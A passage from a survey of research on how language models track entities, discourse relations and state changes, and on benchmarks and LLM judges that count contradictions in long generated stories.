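The circuits for any two of the 13 relations shared between 80 and 120 of their top 200 connections. Miao and Kan take such results as signs of a shared representation of discourse relations, but much of the shared part may instead handle the format, which requires choosing between two listed options. How much two circuits overlapped also didn't predict how well one worked in place of the other (the correlation was −0.007).

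The circuits found in the Penn Discourse Treebank carried over well to other annotation schemes. With 200 connections, they did about as well as circuits found directly in the new data. They performed worst on chat between players of a board game, where 100 connections restored only 50 per cent of the preference. Typical failures involved an opening "yay!!!!!" or a sentence with its subject missing, both rare in newspaper text.

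GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and the connections found only in its discourse circuits, not in circuits for features such as negation or synonyms, were mostly between layers 8 and 20. This roughly matches the probe results, although the models and methods differ. Of the five features tested, coreference had the circuit that overlapped least with the discourse circuits.

### Connecting a person with a drink

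To follow a story, a model has to keep each person's attributes apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand. Asked where Bob lives, the model must combine Bob with Thailand and answer Bangkok. They proposed that the network gives both members of a pair the same internal label, a *binding ID*, and answers by finding the country whose label matches the person's. In their account the label is a vector that the network adds to the vector for the word:

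$$\text{activation of the } k\text{-th country} = f(\text{country}) + b(k)$$

If this is right, swapping the two labels while leaving the words alone should reverse the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second label by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. They did the same for the people. These are the accuracies of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, judged by the original text:

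| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' labels swapped | 0% | 3% |
| People's labels swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, both changed | 97% | 100% |

This is strong causal evidence. Labels estimated from texts about fruit also worked on the countries task with three people, restoring accuracy to 80 per cent, where guessing gives 33 per cent. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

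Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps in more detail with stories about two characters. Here is one built on their pattern: "Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee." The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct the computation goes roughly like this:

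1. The network labels each person, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first person, Carla the second, and coffee the second drink. The labels for people and objects sit at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
2. By layers 33 to 38, copies of these labels have reached the drinks. The activation at "coffee" now contains "second person", "second object" and "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their labels to the last token of the prompt.
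4. Attention compares those labels with the ones stored at each drink, finds the match at "coffee", and brings back the label "second drink". The last token holds it from about layer 34 to layer 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses that label to find the second drink in the story and fetches the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 *lookbacks*. A transformer processes text from left to right, without access to the question that comes later, so it stores labels that it can search for once the question appears.

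The best evidence for the two stages comes from copying the last token's activation from a second story into the run on the original story. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is the first drink. If the copied activation comes from a layer after 56, the model answers "tea", because the activation already contains the word. If it comes from layers 34 to 52, the model answers "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation at those layers contains only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A model that simply passed the answer along would not produce this result.

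The experiments used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but don't measure how often. Real texts also say several things about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found that, in passages of several sentences, simple probes can read two numbers from the activations, one for the entity and one for the relation, like the row and column of a table.

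### Crowded texts

Order labels work well for two or three people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine open models (2 to 72 billion parameters) on lists of up to 20 pairs and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

In the first text of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. A second text has Joe loving ale, Ann loving pie and Pete loving jam, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first, and the answer revealed what the activation contained:

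| Way of retrieving | What the copied activation contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "the word *pie*" | pie |

A model needs the third way, although it looks redundant, to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" The word "Tim" comes before "tea", so its activation can't contain anything about tea, and searching for a person marked with tea would find nothing.

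With 20 pairs, position determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where the positional signal was imprecise and often pointed to a neighbouring pair. Feng and Steinhardt had found that a model confuses two entities when their labels are too similar. This may explain the imprecision, since 20 labels are harder to keep apart than two. The other two ways of retrieving are more exact and compensate for much of it. A formula combining all three matched the answer probabilities of a small Gemma 2 model with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

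The signals also weakened when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the pairs, up to 10,000 tokens in all. The positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first pair, and the lexical signal declined. The researchers suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

How many pairs a model can hold depends on more than its size. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its level for a single pair to guessing. For a model that recalls one pair 96 per cent of the time, with guessing at 4 per cent, the halfway point is 50 per cent. Across 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with older training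 methods and 16 for newer ones. The Pythia models ranged only from 3 to 6, although the largest was 29 times the size of the smallest. A model gets about half the answers wrong at this number of pairs, so it can reliably hold fewer.

*Slot Machines* (2026) found that models often failed on sentences about only two people when the attributes of both fell on the same word. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", for example, "food" is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing on such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

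### Choosing a pronoun

Competing signals also affect which pronoun a model chooses. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which people with different occupations use different pronouns, which models often get wrong. If a story refers to an accountant as "she" and a baker as "he", then returns to the accountant, one signal in the network links the accountant to "she", another favours the most recent pronoun, "he", and a third favours whichever pronoun is stereotypical for accountants. Interventions showed that all three affect the output, and together they accounted for 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' behaviour. A correct pronoun is therefore weak evidence that a model has tracked the person, since the most recent or stereotypical pronoun is often correct too.

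*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) traced how a language model handles pronouns for groups, such as "they" for two people. Two attention heads in layer 23 focus on the possible antecedents and attend more to the second person than to the first. Heads in earlier layers tell them that the two people form a group. These heads do much the same job as the ones that connected "again" with an earlier event, which Takmaz and colleagues switched off in their study of coherence illusions.

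### Keeping up with changes

The labels discussed so far describe facts that don't change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to the numbered-box test to study how models handle changes, such as putting a watch into a box or taking a jar out.

If a model updated a record of all the boxes after every step, a probe at the end of the prompt should be able to recover the location of every object. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes stayed below 30 per cent accuracy for the objects mentioned in the text, where guessing gives about 12. Probes that tested only whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The network also didn't work through the steps in order across its layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that models keep no running record and instead gather the relevant information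 all at once when they reach the question.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, and Prakash and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which simple probes could read the changing states of entities. But the account also predicted errors. Removing an object was found to add a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, not just in the box it came from. If Niels takes the ledger out of the drawer and puts it in the safe, such a tag could stop the model from naming the ledger as the contents of the safe. Tang and colleagues confirmed failures that follow from such a tag, and cancelling it fixed some of them.

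Networks can learn a more systematic method when a task requires it. Li and colleagues trained small models to report the order of a set of objects after up to 100 rearrangements. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs in one layer, then combined those pairs in the next, rather than following the steps one by one, so 100 steps need only about seven layers. Some models also first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training examples, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Tang and colleagues suspect that models use no such method on the box task because each step names its objects, so searching the text is usually enough.

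*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes by difficulty and tests sequences of up to about 64,000 of them. The examples from stories below are invented:

| Kind of change | In a program | In a story | Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | `let x = 4` | Ida was born in Aarhus. | do well |
| Replaced | `x = 2` | The book is now in the safe. | do well |
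| Depends on its old value | `x = x + 5` | Niels put 200 kroner more in the till. | get much worse with length |
| Depends on another item | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Ida and Niels swapped keys. | get much worse with length, to near zero on the hardest |

The first two kinds need only the latest statement about an item, which a search can find, while the other two need every earlier step. Most facts about characters in a novel are probably of the first two kinds, so this limit matters more for following program code or money changing hands in a plot than for remembering a heroine's name.

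### Short prompts and long documents

Almost all the interventions used template texts of a few sentences. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), for instance, covers a single swap between boxes, with objects whose names are one token long. The models were open and most were small, the main exception being Llama-3.1-405B, which Prakash and colleagues included. The texts with 10,000 tokens of filler came closest to real documents, but the filler deliberately contained nothing a reader would need to remember.

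The researchers also supplied the texts, each ending in a question that specified what the model had to look up. A model writing a novel gets no such question. It has to retrieve Niels's name from its own earlier text whenever the story comes back to him. If it called him Lars on page 40, the context contains two names for the same brother, and a lookback that works perfectly can return either one.

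## Errors found in long generated text

Evaluators can directly test how well a model keeps track of its own text by having it write and then marking the errors. Human readers did the marking at first, but language models now do most of it, so the results also depend on how well those models detect errors.

### Ten readers per paragraph

By 2021, crowd workers could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's news paragraphs from human ones. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had trained workers read paragraphs more closely. The researchers gave several models the first sentence of a news article, and each model continued it for 80 to 145 tokens. Ten workers read each paragraph, highlighted every problem they noticed and gave it one of ten labels. Five labels cover language: grammar, straying from the opening sentence, redundancy, self-contradiction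 and general incoherence. Three cover false statements, and two mark claims or jargon that a reader would have to look up. The workers highlighted about 41,000 passages in 1,300 paragraphs.

Incoherence, factual mistakes and violations of common sense became rarer from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-3. Grammar mistakes and straying from the opening sentence stopped declining once models reached 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself less than most of the larger models. Dou and colleagues explain that its text made so little sense that it rarely contained a claim that could later be contradicted. A low count of contradictions therefore indicates better text only if the text is otherwise readable.

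Individual workers missed most errors. A single worker highlighted only 9 per cent of the words that at least one of the other nine had called self-contradictory, and 35 per cent of those called redundant. Workers also raised many false alarms, especially in good text. With its best settings, GPT-3 seemed to make no more errors than human journalists, so one of the researchers reread 160 of the highlighted passages. Dou and colleagues estimate from this check that 48 per cent of the marks on GPT-3's paragraphs were real errors, but only 9 per cent of those on the human articles.

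### Counting contradictions in long stories

A paragraph of a hundred words gives a model little chance to forget the colour of a character's eyes. ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, published in March 2026, consists of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts supply only a plot idea, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. Li and colleagues sort errors into 19 subtypes:

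| Group | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World | rules of the story's world, social norms, geography |
| Facts and details | appearance, names, quantities |
| Narration | point of view, tone, style |

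In one generated story, a man called Dorian has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". In another, a box of donated books is labeled 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother donating them in the late 1970s.

An automatic checker, built on OpenAI's model o4-mini, looks for such errors in four stages:

1. The model reads the story with a separate prompt for each of the five groups and extracts passages that might conflict with others.
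2. It compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and the reason they clash.
4. It puts everything into a standard format, so that a person can look up the quotations.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the score is a density. If model *m* makes $e_{m,i}$ errors in story *i*, which has $w_{m,i}$ words, then its *consistency error density* over *N* stories is

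$$\mathrm{CED}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_{m,i}}{w_{m,i}/10{,}000}$$

Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with five stories:

| Story | Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1.43. The paper's worked example gives 1.83 because it divides the six errors by the total of 32,800 words instead of averaging over stories as the formula does. Averaging over stories gives the 800-word story as much weight as the 10,000-word one.

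The leading models in the test date from 2025. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 |

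An appendix lists 0.302 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.305 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and GPT-5 made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were less than a seventh as long. Most models wrote much shorter stories than the prompts asked for. Most also made more errors when given only a plot idea.

Details and timelines together accounted for 89 per cent of GPT-5's errors, 82 per cent of Gemini's and 85 per cent of Claude's. Tests of entity tracking examine the same things.

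### Length, distance and uncertainty

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in line with length, most clearly for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, where the correlation between the two was 0.97. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.48. A story twice as long has about four times as many pairs of statements that could contradict each other, so errors would grow much faster than length if a model made up its details afresh each time. The slower growth found here could also arise if the checker missed more and more errors as stories got longer.

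The positions of the errors give some reason to suspect this. If a fact and the statement contradicting it were placed at random in a story, the first of the two would come on average a third of the way through and the second two thirds. For contradictions about dates, places, quantities, names, memories and the rules of the story's world, the fact came on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through and the contradicting statement 34 to 49 per cent. Either models tend to contradict what they wrote fairly recently, or the checker misses more contradictions in the second half of the story.

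The average distance between the two halves of a contradiction was 31 per cent of the story for geography and 23 to 30 per cent for the other five categories. In a 9,000-word story, 31 per cent is about 2,800 words, which still falls inside the 4,096-token window that LongPPL, the reweighted perplexity, treats as nearby text. A typical contradiction in these stories would therefore not affect that score.

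Li and colleagues also asked whether models are less certain of themselves where they make errors. They measured *entropy*, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 bits when the model is sure of the next token and 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely. The test covered two small open models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

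| | Qwen3-4B, whole text | Qwen3-4B, errors | Qwen3-30B, whole text | Qwen3-30B, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.073 | 1.280 | 1.144 | 1.281 |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.710 | 0.653 | 0.690 | 0.652 |
| Perplexity | 1.857 | 1.960 | 1.888 | 1.935 |

Entropy was 19 per cent higher in the erroneous passages of the smaller model and 12 per cent higher in those of the larger one. Perplexity was only 6 and 3 per cent higher, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that "the model does not err unknowingly" and suggest that a system could check its work whenever entropy passes a threshold.

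The data don't fully support that conclusion. Contradictions mostly involve names, dates, colours and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are correct. When a writer first mentions a character's eyes, they could be blue, brown or green, so entropy should be high. Li and colleagues compared wrong passages with whole stories, but they needed to compare wrong details with correct ones.

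Errors are also so rare that most alarms based on entropy would be false. Qwen3-4B made 1.7 errors per 10,000 words, or per 500 passages of 20 words. If an alarm flagged the 50 least certain passages and caught 30 per cent of the errors, three times what random flagging would catch, only about one alarm in 100 would be correct. This could still be worth doing if it is easy to recheck a passage against the earlier text, but it would be close to useless as a score for how consistent a story is. Token-level signals contain some information about consistency, as the results for LongPPL and surprisal also suggest, but using it requires knowing which tokens to look at.

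### What one error in eleven stories means

GPT-5's rate of 0.09 errors per story is about one error in every eleven stories, but this figure depends on the checker's accuracy. To test the checker, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write 200 stories with five planted errors each, one from every group. The checker found 550 of the 1,000 errors, doing best on facts and details (62.5 per cent) and worst on narration (35 per cent). Correcting GPT-5's figure for a miss rate of 45 per cent gives 0.16 errors per story, or about one error in every six stories.

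Of the checker's 622 reports, 72 did not match a planted error. Many of these 72 may still have been correct, since Qwen3-235B also makes errors it was not told to make. On the benchmark it made 0.27 such errors per story, which would come to 54 in 200 stories.

Two professional writers of web novels searched the same stories and did far worse, finding an average of 14 per cent of the planted errors according to the results table (17 per cent in the text). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the checker is more reliable than people. But the comparison shows only that the checker finds more errors than people skimming in a hurry. The writers were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If the stories were as long as those the same model wrote for the benchmark, each writer had to get through 540,000 words a day, which would take about 36 hours at an ordinary reading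 pace.

The 45 per cent miss rate is only a guess at how often the checker misses natural errors, which may be subtler than planted ones. A study with a stronger judge suggests that the true number is much higher.

### A stronger judge and longer stories

In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (September 2026), Wan and Chen tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 of the ConStory-Bench prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. They found that the benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 error subtypes occur at least once, so a character whose age changes five times counts as one error. Counted this way, stories of about 10,000 words written in one go had 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Counting every reported contradiction raised these rates to 8.0 and 9.3.

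The 5.4 figure is 48 times GPT-5's score from March. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become 48 times less consistent within a year, so most of the difference must come from the judge and its instructions. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) makes this clearer. It also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but GPT-5 wrote its ConStory-Bench stories with a memory system and had an error density of only 0.185. Under the same judge, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.9 with Wan and Chen's own memory system.

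Wan and Chen show how sensitive the judge is to its instructions. Their prompt tells it to report only errors that appear after a marker in the story. They ran it on 20 stories, first without the marker and then with the marker at the very start. The second run produced almost three times as many reports. Checking the reports by hand, they found that the first run had caught about 38 per cent of the confirmed faults and the second about 91 per cent, while the share of correct reports barely differed. Error densities from different studies therefore can't be compared. Within a study, the scores can still rank models, though Wan and Chen warn that a judge may favour text from its own family of models. ConStory-Bench's checker and its top-ranked model both come from OpenAI.

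Wan and Chen introduced the marker because they suspected that their judge was not listing every contradiction in long stories. When it read whole stories by an early version of their system, it reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. At a constant rate it would have reported about 18 at 100,000 words, so either the stories improved as they went on or the judge stopped listing everything. Wan and Chen then had the judge report only the errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, using the whole preceding story as evidence.

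They tested this method by planting 120 contradictions, some with their two halves up to 101,000 words apart. The judge reported all 120 and put all but one in the right group. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93 per cent in stories of up to 20,000 words and 53 per cent in longer ones. However, the planted statements were blunt, and of 24 planted pairs that did not contradict each other, the judge reported six as contradictions of the type under test. It also listed each real contradiction under about four subtypes, so eight or nine reports may come from only a few distinct faults.

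The stories, of up to 100,000 words, come from two methods that keep track of the plot differently. Both write a chapter at a time from a fixed outline. One rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. The other, Wan and Chen's system, keeps structured notes on each character, past events and unresolved plot threads, and can look up earlier chapters. The table gives reported contradictions per 10,000 words.

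| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With summaries, contradictions were 29 per cent denser at 100,000 words than at 10,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41 per cent denser for GPT-5.6 Luna. With notes, they were 13 and 6 per cent denser, respectively.

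Summaries can introduce errors that the model then repeats. In one story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. By chapter 36 the summary has her "born approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 she gives her birthday as 6 February 1963. An alarm based on entropy would probably miss this, because the wrong year was in the model's context and the model may have repeated it with high confidence. Notes can also preserve mistakes. In another story by GPT-5.6 Luna, which used notes, Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane a few chapters in and keeps the new name.

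### Repetition, drift and abandoned plots

None of the 19 subtypes covers repetition or a change of subject. A story could describe the same quarrel in three chapters in a row, or switch from the quarrel to an unrelated journey, and still get a perfect score as long as no statement contradicted another. Evidence on these faults is older and comes from shorter texts.

GPT-2's typical failure was to repeat itself, either word for word or by writing the same type of section twice. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-3 repeated itself about as often, but at greater length. It would rephrase one idea over several sentences, as in a paragraph on productivity with repeated advice to think about the task and not about productivity. Simple checks for duplicate wording won't detect this, because each sentence is worded differently.

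Drift and repetition pulled against each other. When GPT-3 drew each token from a wide range of candidates, it strayed from the subject more often, and when it kept to the likeliest candidates, it repeated itself more. Dou and colleagues could reduce errors at every setting by adding a *frequency penalty*, which lowers a token's score each time the text uses it:

$$\ell(t) \leftarrow \ell(t) - c(t)\,\alpha$$

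Here $\ell(t)$ is the model's score for token *t* before it turns scores into probabilities, $c(t)$ is the number of times the token has already appeared, and $\alpha$ was 1. The fix suits a paragraph but would work badly in a novel, because each earlier use divides the token's odds by about 2.7. After ten mentions of "Ida", the odds of writing her name again would be about 22,000 times lower, and the same would happen to "the" after ten uses.

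ConStory-Bench counts three subtypes of error that a reader would probably call plot holes: effects without a cause, faulty causal logic and abandoned plot elements. Together they made up a fifth of the contradictions in the stories GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go.

Wan and Chen's judge checked whole stories of every length for only one fault, abandoned plot elements. In one story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the villains vow in chapter 7 to lie in wait for the heroes and never reappear. GPT-5.6 Luna, with notes, abandoned about one thread in a story of 10,000 words and about two in a story of 100,000, a surprisingly small increase for a text ten times as long. The outline may have kept the plot together, but the judge may also have missed some abandoned threads. These are harder to notice than contradictions because the judge has to remember them at the end of the story.

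### Judges and readers

Language models agree with people about coherence most often when they must point to a specific contradiction. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark of storytelling in simulated worlds, a model acting as judge must name the earlier fact, the claim that conflicts with it, why both can't be true and which explanation is missing. The majority verdict of three judges matched human labels 85.7 per cent of the time on 120 stories. *Balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 82.0 per cent. Roughly one verdict in seven therefore disagreed with the human label. If a model makes an error in one story out of ten, false alarms at about that rate would outnumber the real errors.

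Judging the organization of a long document is harder. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments of texts averaging 9,250 tokens and measured how often language models agreed with them. In one part of the test, the models choose the best-structured of several scientific surveys, and in another, the better of two pieces of creative writing. The table shows their agreement with the experts, with and without a list of criteria in the prompt.

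| Judge | Survey structure | Survey structure, with criteria | Creative writing | Creative writing, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 71.5% | 52.7% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.7% | 63.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.1% | 72.8% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.7% | 80.1% | 58.8% | 58.6% |

The criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement on structure by 30 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 7. When the prompt also included reference material, GPT-5.2's agreement fell to 15 per cent. Because it is hard to predict which prompt will work for which model, any single LLM rating of a long document's structure is hard to trust. The creative-writing figures are barely better than chance, but they are weaker evidence about coherence because the experts' preferences there depended largely on style and emotional effect, on which people also differ.

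Language models' ratings are more reliable when averaged over many texts. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on stories, reports that these ratings correlate strongly with human ones when used to rank whole systems, but only moderately to weakly for single stories. A language model can therefore be useful for ranking models in a benchmark but unreliable for telling an author whether a particular manuscript is coherent.

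Even a rough coherence rating can help predict which answers readers prefer. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) used nine measures of quality to predict which of two detailed answers to a question people preferred. Coherence, as rated by a language model, and completeness were the strongest predictors. A simple formula combining the measures did about as well as asking leading language models to choose. Those models were also biased by the order and length of the answers.

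General quality ratings are a poor substitute for searching for contradictions. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade each story from 1 to 10 on five criteria suited to its prompt. The stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from summaries averaged 8.95 at 10,000 words and 8.96 at 100,000, but when the same judge was prompted to look for contradictions, it reported 29 per cent more per 10,000 words in the longer stories.
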